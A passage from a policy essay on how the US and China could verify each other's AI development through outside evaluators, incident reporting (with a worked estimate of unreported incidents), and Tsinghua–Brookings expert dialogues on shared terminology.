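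Remler also wants governments to assess what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, not only how far they trail American ones. This proposal doesn't depend on his view of the Party's nature. An official who rejects his premises could still adopt the tests, and a Chinese agency could run the same tests on American models it can legally access.

Outside evaluators are the only ones on the list who could verify all three acts, provided that they see internal models, test logs and computing records. Even then, a company can choose which projects to show them. Companies that invite evaluators in may also be more careful than those that refuse, so a good report on one is weak evidence about the others. Neither government is likely to trust evaluators the other picked. A joint team, or one from a third country, would have a better chance of being trusted, but it would also need permission to share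 its findings with a foreign government.

*Incident notification* can establish when a developer reported something, but a lack of reports could mean that there were few incidents or that nobody was reporting them. Independent discoveries help to distinguish the two. Suppose a developer reports 8 incidents in a year and outsiders independently find 10, 4 of which the developer also reported. This suggests that the developer reports about 40 per cent of its incidents, so its 8 reports would imply about 20 incidents in all. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely both to be reported and to be found. The same calculation would work for the American and Chinese incident channel if the governments used it and kept count.

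Through expert dialogues, forecasters can at least hear foreign experts state their views instead of imagining them. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the 14 rounds of talks that Tsinghua University had held with the Brookings Institution by June 2026. In it, Tsinghua researcher Xiao Qian writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading, and lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks among the subjects of such talks. People who volunteer for these talks are probably more worried than their colleagues, and none of them can show an outsider a company's test logs.

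The talks have also produced three reports on AI terminology. Forecasters need shared terms to settle whether a developer reported an "incident". Xiao warns that one country may mistake another's technical failure for a deliberate attack. A shared definition would help officials report such a failure before other countries had to guess at its cause.
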